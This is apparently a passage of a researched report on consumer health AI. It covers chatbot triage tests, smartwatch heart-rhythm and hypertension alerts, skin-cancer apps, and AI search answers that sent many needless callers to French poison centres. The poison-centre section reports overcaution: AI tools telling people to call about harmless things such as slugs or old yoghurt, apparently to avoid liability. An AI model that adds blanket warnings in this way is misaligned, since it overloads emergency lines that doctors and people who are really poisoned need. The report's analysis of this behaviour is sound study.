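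A lay reader would not have spotted the errors from the chatbot's explanations. In the version of the asthma case with findings, the patient had wheezed for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and could blow out air at only about 62% of their personal best. The chatbot recognised that this needed prompt attention, but pointed out that the patient could still speak in full sentences. This was true and reassuring, but only someone who knows how asthma attacks progress would see why it was not enough.

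The chatbot also had to state its confidence, which averaged 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong. The difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for case difficulty. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports the same problem with other products, which stated high confidence in 96% of their answers, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency.

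### Relatives who play symptoms down

In the cases with two acceptable levels, telling the chatbot that friends or family had minimised the symptoms made it more likely to change its answer. Its recommendation differed from its recommendation for the basic version of the case in 32 of 240 answers with such a statement and 8 of 240 without one.

This is good evidence that the remark affects the answer, but weaker evidence that it makes the answer dangerous. Of the 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more. Only three of the 480 answers fell below the range the physicians accepted. In the clear-cut cases that needed a doctor within two days or an emergency room visit, the chatbot recommended too little care in 18% of answers without the remark and 13% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

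The patient's race and gender had no statistically significant effect, but the test had too few errors to rule out a difference between Black and white patients that would matter in practice.

### Crisis alerts that came and went

ChatGPT Health can display a banner with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, an American helpline. The researchers tested it with seven scenarios in which the patient had suicidal thoughts, again with and without medical findings and in 16 variants.

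| Kind of scenario | Scenarios | Answers with a banner |
|---|---|---|
| Active suicidal thoughts, method identified | 3 | 16 of 96 (17%) |
| Active suicidal thoughts, no method identified | 3 | 23 of 96 (24%) |
| Passive suicidal thoughts | 1 | 2 of 32 (6%) |

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the alerts as inverted, appearing more reliably when the risk was lower. The counts support this only weakly. In each of the first two groups, a single scenario produced all the banners, so the gap between 17% and 24% reflects the difference between two scenarios. The least severe scenario, the only one with passive thoughts, had a lower rate than either group, although four of the six scenarios with active thoughts produced no banner.

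The alerts were erratic, though. In one scenario, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none when it also contained normal test results. Normal blood tests do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous. Users could not predict this difference, and they should not take a missing banner as a sign that they do not need help.

### Does a required letter cause the errors?

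According to the trade magazine Medical Economics, an OpenAI spokesperson responded that the test did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The spokesperson said the company had built the tool for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions, and was still improving it during a limited release before making it more widely available. A limited release is hard to reconcile with Mount Sinai's statement that 40 million people a day were using the tool, though that figure may refer to health questions put to ChatGPT as a whole.

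The journal's reviewers had raised the same doubt about the format. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that single-letter answers are easier to score consistently. They also argued that real users would probably get worse advice, because the test's descriptions were tidy and complete. The Oxford conversations support the second argument, since users often left out information that the models needed.

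In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the objection by giving the 60 cases, without the variations in race or family remarks, to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They varied whether the message used the original wording or a patient's style, and whether the model had to choose a letter or could answer freely. Two of the six models also classified the free answers into the four levels.

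| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | All 60 cases: acceptable advice | Four emergency cases: under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The answer format clearly affects how models respond, but requiring a letter did not cause the errors in this test. The models appeared to miss the most emergencies when the answer format was unrestricted. An earlier version of the paper used a smaller set of cases and claimed that natural conversation corrects triage errors. In that set, three models chose the emergency letter for an asthma attack at most 24% of the time but always recommended emergency care in free text. The effect reversed with the original 60 cases, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew the general claim.

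Every free-text answer that counted as a missed emergency recommended seeing a doctor that day. For the ketoacidosis case without test results, a typical answer told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check them. The scoring reduced this plan to "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". In the whole experiment, 60% of the free-text answers made the urgency depend on something the patient had to check or report, and 37% asked a question.

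Such a plan may be good medical advice, and a physician who reviewed 23 sampled answers rated 20 of them safe. But the patient has to notice the condition, understand it, carry out the check and act on the result. The Oxford participants had trouble with the much simpler task of picking the right suggestion from two or three. A plan that is safe when the user follows every step may be less safe for someone who remembers only "see a doctor today".

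The critique also does not show that the chatbots handled asthma correctly. When the message described only symptoms, most answers in all four formats recommended less than emergency care. The reviewing physician thought this was defensible for a patient who could still speak in full sentences, but the three Mount Sinai physicians had classified the case as an emergency based on guidelines. The dispute over this case is therefore about medicine as well as how to test a chatbot.

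For the asthma case with findings, the newer models correctly chose the emergency room in all 12 attempts with the original prompt, while ChatGPT Health had done so in three of 16. The prompt's format was the same, so the format cannot explain the difference. ChatGPT Health appears to have run on a small model, GPT-5 mini, at the time. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a release to American users on 23 July, six months after the test, so the January error rates may not apply to the current product.

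### Testing the advice and testing the pair

The Mount Sinai researchers measured the advice a chatbot gives when it receives a complete description, while the Oxford researchers measured what people decided after describing the situation to a chatbot themselves. A chatbot could pass the first kind of test while its users still made the wrong choice. GPT-4o chose the right course of action 65% of the time on its own, but at most 44% of its users did. A trial with people can also easily miss a dangerous weakness in the advice. None of the Oxford trial's ten scenarios was an asthma attack, so it could not have found the error that dominated the ChatGPT Health results.

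Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test between the two, in which the chatbot may ask questions and gets answers that researchers wrote in advance. This would show whether it asks the right questions, and would avoid the unrealistic patients that language models simulate. But the scripted answers are always clear, and only a trial with people would show how often real people misunderstand a question or don't know how fast they are breathing.

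Records of real use show how people use these tools outside a study, but they don't always allow a fair comparison between tools. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 completed sessions in 2025 on Symptomate, a public symptom checker. Users chose between a traditional questionnaire and a conversational version built on a language model, and could report what care they planned to seek. Because users chose their version, a difference in the care they planned to seek could reflect who preferred each version rather than what it advised.

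Until such trials exist for the products people now use, lay users need a rule that works even when they can't spot a bad answer. The ChatGPT Health researchers advise people to seek medical care directly for worsening or concerning symptoms, such as chest pain, shortness of breath or a change in mental state, and not to rely solely on a chatbot. Someone having the asthma attack in their test would probably recognise their symptoms in that list. The patient with ketoacidosis might not, because the main symptoms were thirst, frequent urination and mild nausea. People with type 1 diabetes would need a more specific rule, which their doctor can give them before they fall ill.

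## Smartwatch health alerts and skin-lesion apps

Unlike a chatbot, which people must think to consult, a smartwatch can warn a wearer who feels well. Apple's watch notifies the wearer when its readings suggest an irregular heart rhythm or high blood pressure, but otherwise displays nothing, so it gives no all-clears. Many phone apps that assess moles from a photograph give both warnings and all-clears, usually as "high risk" and "low risk".

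### Who follows a heart-rhythm alert

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. It often comes and goes unnoticed, so many people do not know they have it. In *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation*, Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues (2019) tested whether the Apple Watch could detect it. Apple funded the study, which recruited 419,297 people who said they did not have the condition. Over a median of 117 days, the watch notified 2,161 of them (0.52%) of an irregular pulse. The researchers then offered these people a remote consultation and posted them a patch that records the heart's electrical activity for up to a week.

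Of the 450 people who returned a usable patch, 34% had atrial fibrillation while wearing it. Some of the other 66% may also have had correct alerts, because people put the patch on an average of about 13 days after the alert, and the fibrillation could have stopped by then. When the watch sent another notification while someone was wearing the patch, the patch confirmed it 84% of the time. But the watch had already flagged these people once, so fibrillation was more common among them than among watch wearers in general. The share of first alerts that were correct is probably between 34% and 84%. Only people with an alert received a patch, so the study could not measure how many cases the watch missed.

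Of the 1,376 notified people who answered a survey 90 days later, 57% had contacted a doctor or other provider outside the study. Including the study's own doctors raises the figure to 76% (Stanford Medicine, 2019). The remaining quarter or so had contacted no provider, even though the study offered them a consultation.

People respond less often when nobody follows up. Kakei, Senoo and colleagues (2026), in *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after "Possible AF" alerts*, studied 3,820 people in Japan aged 60 or over who were taking medication for high blood pressure. The participants spent three months using a home blood-pressure monitor that also records the heart's rhythm. Of the 1,700 who received at least one alert showing "possible atrial fibrillation" and advice to see a doctor, only 399 (23.5%) went because of it within three months.

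Cardiologists who later examined the recordings confirmed atrial fibrillation in 220 of the 1,700, or 12.9%. Kakei and colleagues therefore think staying at home was partly reasonable. But the participants did not know which alerts were right, and many seem to have relied on whether they felt palpitations, which is a poor clue. People who felt none on the day of the alert had about half the odds of seeing a doctor, although the monitor is most useful for finding fibrillation that people can't feel. The researchers found that 105 of the 220 confirmed cases still had no diagnosis from a doctor after a year.

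False alarms can also cause anxiety in people who do respond. *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals* describes 86 people who contacted a research team about irregular-rhythm notifications, mostly from blood-pressure cuffs. Five turned out to have atrial fibrillation. Of the 76 people the team reached, 26 reported mild anxiety about the notifications and six reported moderate anxiety.

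### Blood pressure and the silent watch

In September 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) cleared Apple's hypertension notification for adults aged 22 and over without a diagnosis of high blood pressure. The watch doesn't measure blood pressure. Apple (2025) explains that an optical sensor records changes in blood volume under the skin for 60 seconds about every two hours. Software scores each recording for signs of hypertension, averages the scores over 30 days, and notifies the wearer if the average is above a threshold.

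Apple chose a threshold that keeps false alarms rare but misses many people with hypertension. According to Japan's medical-device regulator, the PMDA, the validation study's targets were 90% specificity and 30% sensitivity. The study compared the watch with a blood-pressure cuff that participants used twice a day. The watch flagged 241 of the 585 people with hypertension (41.2% sensitivity) and sent no notification to 1,179 of the 1,278 without it (92.3% specificity). It did better with more severe hypertension, but still missed 46% of those cases.

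More than half of the 99 false alarms went to people whose blood pressure was raised but not high enough to count as hypertension, and these people might benefit from knowing it was raised. The chance of receiving a false alarm also increases over time. In a smaller study covering six 30-day periods, about 14% of people without hypertension received at least one, compared with 8% in a single period.

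What an alert means for a particular wearer depends on the base rate, which rises with age. Jordana Cohen, Adam Bress and colleagues applied the watch's sensitivity and specificity to a national health survey. ConsultantLive's *Apple Watch Hypertension Notifications May Give False Reassurance* reports that they used 3,983 participants, who represented 127 million American adults. Among people aged 60 or over with no diagnosis, 45% had hypertension. For 1,000 such people, the calculation is:

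| | Notification | No notification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 185 | 265 | 450 |
| No hypertension | 42 | 508 | 550 |
| Total | 227 | 773 | 1,000 |

An alert raises the probability of hypertension from 45% to 81% (185 of 227). Without an alert, it falls only to 34% (265 of 773). For adults under 30, University of Utah Health (2026) gives a starting probability of 14%, which rises to 47% with an alert and falls to 10% without one. An older person whose watch has given no alert is therefore more than twice as likely to have hypertension as a person under 30 who has no watch (34% versus 14%).

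These results assume that the watch is equally accurate at every age, but in Apple's validation study it caught more cases among people aged 60 or over and also gave them more false alarms. If its sensitivity for them is about 52% and its specificity 86%, which would roughly fit Apple's figures, the probabilities become 75% with an alert and 31% without. The conclusion about what it means to get no alert hardly changes.

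The feature's official statement of intended use includes the sentence "The absence of a notification does not indicate the absence of hypertension." Apple also reminds users during set-up that not everyone with hypertension will get a notification. But users see that reminder once, then may wear the watch for years. Someone who knows the watch checks for high blood pressure and has never received an alert can easily conclude that their blood pressure is fine. The University of Pennsylvania, where Cohen works, warns of this false confidence, although the analysis did not measure how common it is.

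People would not have to skip blood pressure measurements very often because of a silent watch to cancel out the benefit of the alerts. Suppose that half of the 1,000 older people would have had their blood pressure measured this year anyway, and that 57% of those with an alert see a doctor, as in the heart-rhythm study. The alerts then lead to about 53 extra diagnoses (185 × 0.57 × 0.5). Of the 265 people the watch missed, about 132 would have had a measurement anyway. If 40% of them skipped it because their watch had shown nothing, the feature would prevent as many diagnoses as it produced. With the Japanese follow-up rate of 23.5%, the break-even point would be about 16%.

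The watch also sends no notification when it has too little data to assess the wearer, as happened with 83 of the 1,942 participants in the PMDA's account of the study. A monthly message could distinguish "not enough data" from "no signs found", but the latter sounds more like an all-clear than silence does. A reminder to use a cuff, sent whatever the watch has found, would avoid this problem. The reminder matters most for older wearers, because a third of those without an alert have hypertension.

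### Skin apps that return "low risk"

People who use a skin app have usually noticed a particular mole and want to know whether it is dangerous. As with a mushroom app, they would probably take the absence of a warning to mean that it is safe. Warning-only design therefore suits background monitors better than apps that people consult.

The standard historical review, *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults* (Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues, 2020), found only nine studies, covering six named apps. For a low-risk result, one app displayed "Typical", SkinVision displayed "Not much to worry about" with advice to watch for changes, and Mole Detective told users they did not need a consultation.

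SkinVision had the best results. In one study it caught 88% of melanomas, the most dangerous common skin cancer, and correctly rated 79% of other lesions "low risk". Freeman and colleagues applied these rates to a hypothetical group of 1,000 adults, 30 of them with a melanoma. The app would miss four melanomas and give more than 200 false alarms. It would rate about 770 people "low risk", and roughly 0.5% of them would have a melanoma, compared with 3% of the whole group.

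That all-clear is much stronger evidence than the absence of a hypertension alert from a watch. It cuts the odds of disease by more than 83%, while the absence of an alert cuts them by 36%, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' post *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension*. But as with mushrooms, the all-clear may not be strong enough evidence to justify skipping the doctor. At a risk of 0.5%, doing so makes sense only if a missed melanoma is less than about 200 times as bad as a needless appointment. Unlike someone who has eaten a mushroom, the user can still see a doctor if the mole changes, which makes a missed melanoma less harmful.

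Real users would probably get worse results than these. In most of the nine studies, clinicians or researchers took the photographs, and some studies excluded lesions that were hard to diagnose. In one, the app could not assess 45% of the images. *From ABCD to AI* reports that apps with a claimed sensitivity of 95% often struggle to reach 80% when lay people use them.

Recent tests show large differences between products. Khusainov (2026), in *Ни одно из 10 приложений для проверки родинок не распознало рак кожи*, describes a test of ten popular apps, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* on 1 December 2026. The researchers used clinical photographs of nearly 200 lesions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. No app reliably identified both cancers and harmless lesions, and one missed all 20 melanomas. Even allowing for chance in the selection of images, that app is unlikely to catch more than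 about one melanoma in seven.

SkinVision did much better than that in a study by Ghent University Hospital, with a sensitivity of 83%. In *Response to media coverage about the study by UZ Gent*, the company calls this "a solid result" and points out that the data date from 2021 to 2023. A user might judge the figure differently, since it means the app gives an all-clear to about one dangerous lesion in six. The app also gives many false alarms. In *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App*, it flagged 224 of 1,204 pigmented lesions, while dermatologists considered nine suspicious.

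### What people do after "low risk"

Swain, Masic and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients' Trust*, asked 879 Dutch adults to imagine that they had used an app to check a mole. Half were to imagine that they were worried about it, and half that they were curious. Each person saw a high-risk and a low-risk result from AI alone, and one of each from AI with a dermatologist's review. These are the shares who said they would make a doctor's appointment that day or within a week:

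| Result | Worried users | Curious users |
|---|---|---|
| "High risk", AI alone | 93% | 88% |
| "High risk", AI and dermatologist | 95% | 93% |
| "Low risk", AI alone | 36% | 32% |
| "Low risk", AI and dermatologist | 29% | 28% |

Most people would therefore follow a warning, but about a third would not put off an appointment because of an all-clear from AI alone. Another fifth would see a doctor when they had time. The remaining 45% would do nothing further or see a doctor only if the mole changed.

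Swain and colleagues classify a prompt appointment after a "low risk" result as neglect of the advice, because such appointments add to doctors' workload, though it may be sensible caution for the patient. Suppose 100 people with skin cancer use an AI-only app that catches 83 cases, and they act as the participants said they would. About 11 would not see a doctor within a week after a false all-clear, and another eight would not despite a correct warning. Under-reliance would then cause nearly as many delays as over-reliance. However, the participants were stating intentions about an imaginary mole, and they were members of a hospital's patient panel whose average age was 62.

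In 2019 a Dutch insurer offered SkinVision free to 2.2 million adults. *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection* (Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues, 2023) used insurance records to compare 18,960 users with 56,880 similar non-users. Among the 11,919 users who received only low-risk results, 3.5% had claims for benign moles or skin tumours in the following year, against 1.7% of their comparison group. A low-risk result evidently did not reassure everyone, but people who download such an app are probably already more worried about their skin, and the records do not show how many others cancelled a planned visit. Swain and colleagues cite a pilot in three Dutch general practices, *Artificial intelligence in mobile health for skin cancer diagnostics at home* (Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues, 2023), in which 54% of patients with a benign lesion and a low-risk result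 would have felt reassured enough to cancel.

In the same records, 4.3% of users with only low-risk results had a claim for a cancerous or precancerous lesion within the year, slightly more than the 4.0% in their comparison group. The app may have missed some of these lesions, but users may also have photographed the wrong spot. General practitioners and dermatologists in *Mobile health apps for skin cancer triage in the general population* feared this kind of mistake, because lay people cannot reliably tell which spots are suspicious and an app does not examine the whole skin. A "low risk" result applies only to the photographed lesion, but a user may think it covers the rest of their skin.

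Human review can catch some misses. In the Dutch programme, dermatologists also reviewed the photographs, and changed about one in 36 of the AI's low-risk ratings to high risk (2.8%) and about one in three of its high-risk ratings to low risk (34%). Swain and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, that dermatologists review only the high-risk results. This would save the most appointments per photograph reviewed, but it would not correct any false low-risk ratings.

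### What the law regulates

American and European law both depend heavily on what the maker says a product is for. In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. Apple's hypertension notification is in Class II, the middle of three risk classes. Apple obtained clearance by showing that the feature was "substantially equivalent" to software already on the market that hospital clinicians use to look for a heart-muscle disease. The FDA's summary covers the feature's accuracy and whether people could use it safely, but includes no study of whether users later got a diagnosis or skipped a check because they had seen no alert.

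These requirements do not apply to wellness products. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software from device law if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. A watch that displays a runner's heart rate can therefore be exempt, but device law covers a notification of possible hypertension from the same optical sensor.

In the European Union, a medical device needs a CE mark, the maker's declaration that it meets the legal requirements. When Freeman and colleagues wrote, skin apps were in the lowest risk class, so makers could apply the mark without an independent inspection. The Medical Device Regulation, which replaced those rules in 2021, generally puts software that informs diagnosis in a higher class and requires an outside body to assess it. Some older products could stay on sale during a transition period. Like American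 law, the regulation excludes wellness software and applies to products based on the purpose their makers state.

A general chatbot may escape both sets of rules for this reason. Someone can show it a photograph of a mole and get the same kind of verdict that a skin app would give. Shah and Agarwal (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, tested ChatGPT alongside three skin apps. But if a chatbot's maker offers it as a general assistant and makes no claim about diagnosing skin cancer, regulators may not count it as a medical device, even if people use it to check moles. The boundary is uncertain because regulators can look beyond the label for evidence of what a maker intends. A company that advertised its chatbot for checking moles would be much more likely to need clearance.

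Dedicated apps do not always have clearance either. *Advancements in Diagnosis of Neoplastic and Inflammatory Skin Diseases* cites an analysis of 41 skin apps, none of which had FDA approval. Consumer-protection law can still apply after a product goes on sale. The US Federal Trade Commission fined the marketers of Mole Detective and MelApp for deceptively claiming that the apps could accurately assess melanoma risk.

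A statement of intended use limits what a maker may claim, but it has little effect on what users conclude. Freeman and colleagues note that all the skin apps carried disclaimers that the result was only a guide and could not replace medical advice, and argue that the makers were trying to evade responsibility. In IEEE Spectrum's *Skin Monitoring Apps Fail to Detect Melanomas*, Jonathan Deeks, who co-wrote the review, objects that the apps did not show users their error rates. Users cannot judge how far to trust "Not much to worry about" from the words "Not a diagnosis", but they could if the disclaimer included an error rate, such as "misses about one melanoma in ten".

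### Wide access or limits

The argument for wide access to the watch's alerts is that hypertension usually causes no symptoms, about half of the adults who have it do not know, and millions of people already wear the sensor. An alert is also easy to check with a cuff, and across all eligible American adults, 69% of those with an alert would have hypertension. The argument depends mainly on people continuing to measure their blood pressure when the watch gives no alert.

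The case is weaker for skin apps, because a warning can lead to surgery. In the Dutch programme, 6.0% of users had a claim for a cancerous or precancerous lesion, compared with 4.6% of non-users. That is about 270 more people than expected, some of whom may have benefited from earlier treatment. But about 800 more people than expected had claims for benign lesions, and general practitioners performed more than twice as many biopsies and excisions on users as on non-users. Each additional cancerous or precancerous lesion cost €2,567 to find, including €1,843 spent on benign lesions. *AI-based skin cancer detection*, a commentary on the study, notes that this may be comparable to the cost of finding one through full-body examinations by a dermatologist. On that view, some of the extra care reflects better access to diagnosis.

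Smak Gregoor and colleagues suggest offering the app mainly to people at high risk, such as those who have had skin cancer, because a larger share of its warnings would then be correct. Their own data do not yet support this. The 885 users with a history of cancerous or precancerous lesions had fewer claims for skin cancer than similar non-users, and about as many for benign lesions. These users may already have been seeing a dermatologist regularly, which would leave little for the app to detect.

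## French poison centres and callers sent by AI answers

From late July 2026, calls to France's poison centres rose sharply, and staff blamed AI answers that had frightened people about harmless things. A poison centre is a round-the-clock telephone service whose doctors and nurses tell callers whether something they have swallowed, touched or inhaled is dangerous. The false alarms took up a telephone line that other people needed, whereas the cost of a false alarm from a skin app falls mostly on the user and their insurer.

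### Slugs, yoghurt and one telephone line

Lellouche (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, reported on 22 July that Google was introducing AI Overviews in France, two years after their American launch. AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes in answer to a search. Jérôme Langrand, who heads the Paris poison centre, dates the launch to 23 July and told Agence France-Presse (AFP) that calls then rose abruptly, at times by more than 100%. AFP's report of 26 November, carried by Noovo Info, also gives figures for four other cities. *ChatGPT напугал, Google перестраховался, врачи не справляются. ИИ перегрузил токсикологические центры Франции* (Antipov, 2026) and *Pourquoi les centres antipoison sont submergés d'appels depuis plusieurs mois ?* (Korvaul, 2026) add daily numbers for Marseille and Toulouse.

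| Centre | Rise in July and August | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| Marseille | 78% | Recently 140%; about 200 calls a day, twice as many as before July |
| Bordeaux | 51% | – |
| Lyon | 33% | – |
| Toulouse | 22% | 250 to 300 calls a day, against about 100 normally |
| Paris | – | Up to more than 100% since the launch |

The two figures for Marseille differ because 140% is probably a peak. Korvaul describes it as the rise on the busiest days.

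Some callers had serious problems, such as a paracetamol overdose. Others asked whether they could eat a yoghurt one day past its date, or a salad that had contained a slug. Langrand said that callers mentioned consulting Google or ChatGPT in at least half of the calls. Some apologised for ringing about something that seemed harmless to them, saying the AI had scared them and given them the number.

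The Marseille centre was receiving 40 calls an hour between 18:30 and 22:00, and only one person was on duty at night. It has a single line, which emergency doctors also use when a patient in a coma urgently needs an antidote. In Paris, two doctors had already quit, although medical and pharmacy students were helping with the calls.

On 14 October the association of French poison centres asked the health ministry for an extra €2 million a year. The ministry told AFP that it was studying solutions. A doctor who researches AI at the Paris public hospitals wrote to Google, Mistral AI and the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, asking them to improve their tools' answers. None had replied by 26 November.

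### Testing the blame

The timing is good evidence that Google's summaries caused the rise in calls. People in France had used chatbots for years, so chatbots alone would not explain a jump within weeks. The July and August figures include three weeks before the summaries launched. If calls were normal in those weeks, the rise after the launch must have been about 1.5 times the two-month figure, or roughly 118% in Marseille and 33% in Toulouse. Mushroom poisonings that autumn cannot explain why calls stayed high, because the centres counted about 14 a day in the whole country, while Marseille alone was taking about 100 extra calls a day.

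What callers said also fits, but is harder to interpret. If calls double and every extra caller comes from an AI answer, half of all callers will mention one, which is roughly what Langrand reports. But his figure includes people who had consulted Google, and callers before July might also have used Google to look up the centre's number. The callers who apologised are better evidence, because they thought the matter was harmless and so would probably not have rung without the AI's warning.

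Other facts make it harder to attribute the rise in calls to the summaries. Google launched them nationally, yet calls rose by 78% in Marseille and 22% in Toulouse. This may be because AI answers give out some centres' numbers more often than others, which the centres could check by asking callers where they live. Google also launched AI Mode, a conversational version of its search engine, at the same time, so the timing cannot separate the effects of the two products. Demand had also been growing for years. *Poison control centres and alternative forms of communication* (2022) notes that poison centres' patient numbers had risen faster than their number of physicians. Slow growth would not cause a sudden jump, but it would add to any increase measured from an earlier year.

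Belgium offers a partial comparison. The *Rapport Annuel 2025* of its national poison centre, Centre Antipoisons, describes calls prompted by AI as notable. Yet calls about possible exposures rose by only 1.33% that year, to 58,845. Some of the people AI sent to the centre might have rung anyway. If so, counting callers who mention AI overstates how many calls it adds.

French researchers could run a much better test because, according to Anses' *RA Toxicovigilance 2025*, all eight centres record their calls in one database. They could compare daily calls before and after the launch with the same weeks in several earlier years, to account for the season and long-term growth. They could use calls from hospital doctors as a control, since a search summary should not change how often an intensive-care unit needs an antidote. If AI answers caused the surge, calls from the public about harmless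 exposures should have jumped while calls from doctors stayed level. Researchers could also check the result against countries where Google launched the summaries on other dates.

Google could settle the question by switching off the summaries for searches about poisons on randomly chosen days and seeing whether the centres received fewer calls on those days.

### A threshold near zero

Korvaul attributes the warnings to developers' wish to avoid legal liability. The developers have not commented, so this is unconfirmed, but it is plausible. The best threshold for advising a call depends on how much harm false alarms and misses do. A miss could mean a death and a lawsuit, while a needless call to a poison centre does the developer no harm. The best threshold for the developer is therefore zero, which means the tool should advise everyone to call.

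When real danger is rare, most of a tool's warnings will be false alarms, even if it clears many cases. Suppose 100,000 people ask about something they have swallowed, and 100 of them are in danger. A cautious tool warns 99 of the 100 in danger, but also warns half of the others, which is 49,950 people. Only about one warning in 500 is then correct.

### Crying wolf

People who hear many false alarms may stop responding to true ones. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied this effect in *Cry Wolf* (1984). In his experiments, volunteers expected an electric shock, learned that it would not come, and later received another warning, which generally frightened them less. People may still act on a warning that frightens them less, so the experiments don't show whether they would ignore one that mattered.

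Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for the effect among working controllers in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*. They analysed 495 alerts warning American controllers that two aircraft might come too close, of which 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that these controllers were ignoring true alerts or responding more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

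Controllers can look at the radar and judge the danger themselves, which most people cannot do with an unknown berry. Tornado warnings are a closer comparison because they go to the general public. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared parts of the United States with different shares of false warnings. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where that share was higher, and an increase of one standard deviation went with 12% to 29% more deaths. This is a correlation, and places with many false warnings may differ in other ways, but it suggests that the effect can lead to deaths when people cannot check the danger.

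The French callers overloaded the line because they were still following the warnings. But they can easily learn that the warnings are usually false. Unlike a forager who throws away a mushroom, someone who rings about a slug soon hears that there is nothing to worry about. After a few such calls, a parent might ignore the same advice when a child has swallowed a dishwasher tablet.

Or the parent might learn only that AI exaggerates the danger of old food, and still ring about the tablet. That would be a sensible adjustment, much like the controllers'. The number of calls does not show which lesson people are learning, because people who now ignore the warnings do not ring.

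### Sensible callers, longer waits

A needless call takes the caller perhaps five minutes. If about one warning in 500 is correct, callers spend about 42 hours on needless calls for each correct warning. Nearly all these callers over-rely when each case is judged separately, because the advice they follow is wrong. But following such warnings is still a sensible policy for each of them, since almost anyone would give up 42 hours to avoid an untreated poisoning.

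The policy looks different to the other people waiting. Suppose one person answers the telephone at night and calls last five minutes on average. If calls arrive at random, vary in length in the way that textbooks usually assume, and nobody hangs up, then

average wait = average length of a call × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

where the busy share is the fraction of the time that the line is in use. With five calls an hour, the line is busy 42% of the time and the average wait is under four minutes. With ten calls an hour, it is busy 83% of the time and the average wait is 25 minutes. Doubling the number of calls therefore makes the wait seven times as long.

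In the same model, one more call adds about six minutes to other callers' combined waiting time at five calls an hour, and about two and a half hours at ten. Some of those waiting will be doctors with a patient in front of them. In Belgium, health professionals make 16% of the calls about exposures.

The longer wait is what economists call an externality. It falls on people other than the caller and the developer, so neither has much reason to prevent it. Taxpayers would fund the €2 million that the French centres want. That would be about €7 per extra call if all eight centres received 100 extra calls a day, as Marseille did.

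This reasoning does not make every unnecessary call a mistake. Delaying several callers by a combined two and a half hours may be justified for checking an unknown berry that a toddler has eaten, provided that none of those callers is in danger, but not for advice about yoghurt.

### The case for a cautious answer

An AI tool often has too little information to give an all-clear. A parent who types "my son ate a red berry" has not stated the species, the number of berries or the child's weight, all of which a toxicologist can ask about. Early symptoms are also a poor guide. Someone who has taken a dangerous overdose of paracetamol may feel well for most of the first day while the drug damages their liver.

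The Belgian centre's experience supports telling some people to call a poison centre. It found some of the AI tools' referrals very relevant. Other callers had read about poisoning on an AI platform and wanted an expert to confirm the information, a sensible way to use an AI answer. The centre also regards reassuring people as part of its job, because reassurance keeps them from going needlessly to a family doctor or an emergency department. If the alternative is the kind of over-triage that ChatGPT Health showed in its test, an unnecessary call to a poison centre is the smaller error.

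French toxicologists accept much of this argument. Antipov reports that they do not want to discourage calls, for fear of missing a real poisoning. Yophy (2026), in *Google et ChatGPT*, stresses that the centres' complaint should not deter anyone who suspects a poisoning.

Raising the threshold for advising a call for every exposure would reduce trivial calls, such as those about slugs, but it would also miss more poisonings. A tool that was better at separating trivial exposures from dangerous ones could avoid that trade-off, since telling a slightly old yoghurt from an overdose does not require a toxicologist. The centres could give developers a list of common exposures that need no call, together with the exceptions. For everything else, the tool could ask what the person swallowed, how much and when, before advising them whether to call.

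The centres are also considering changes of their own, including a recorded message suggesting that people without symptoms ring back during office hours. This would shorten the queue at night, but it could delay treatment for someone who has taken too much paracetamol or eaten a death cap and still feels well. The message would have to tell such people to stay on the line.

Another option is a fuller website. The Belgian centre launched a new one on 1 December 2025 to answer simple questions, and gives it as one reason requests for information fell that year. But the site was online for only the last month of 2025, so it can explain little of the fall. A French doctor told AFP that it was too early to know whether the changes to the Belgian site had worked.

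Neither measure would guarantee that a hospital gets through. A separate number for doctors would, even if the public went on ringing about yoghurt.

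## Instructions to be sceptical, uncertainty wording and forced pauses

Telling people to be careful with AI advice is easy, and many chatbots already display a notice that their answers may be wrong. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested a stronger warning by telling some people to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on an AI. Those people did no better than the others.

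### An instruction that changed almost nothing

The 131 participants sorted images in two sessions. Some judged whether pictures of faces, objects and landscapes were real photographs or AI-generated. Others sorted coloured shapes into two types, using a rule they had to work out from examples. Participants sorted 216 images on their own in the first session, then sorted them again in the second with a label beside each one that supposedly came from an AI.

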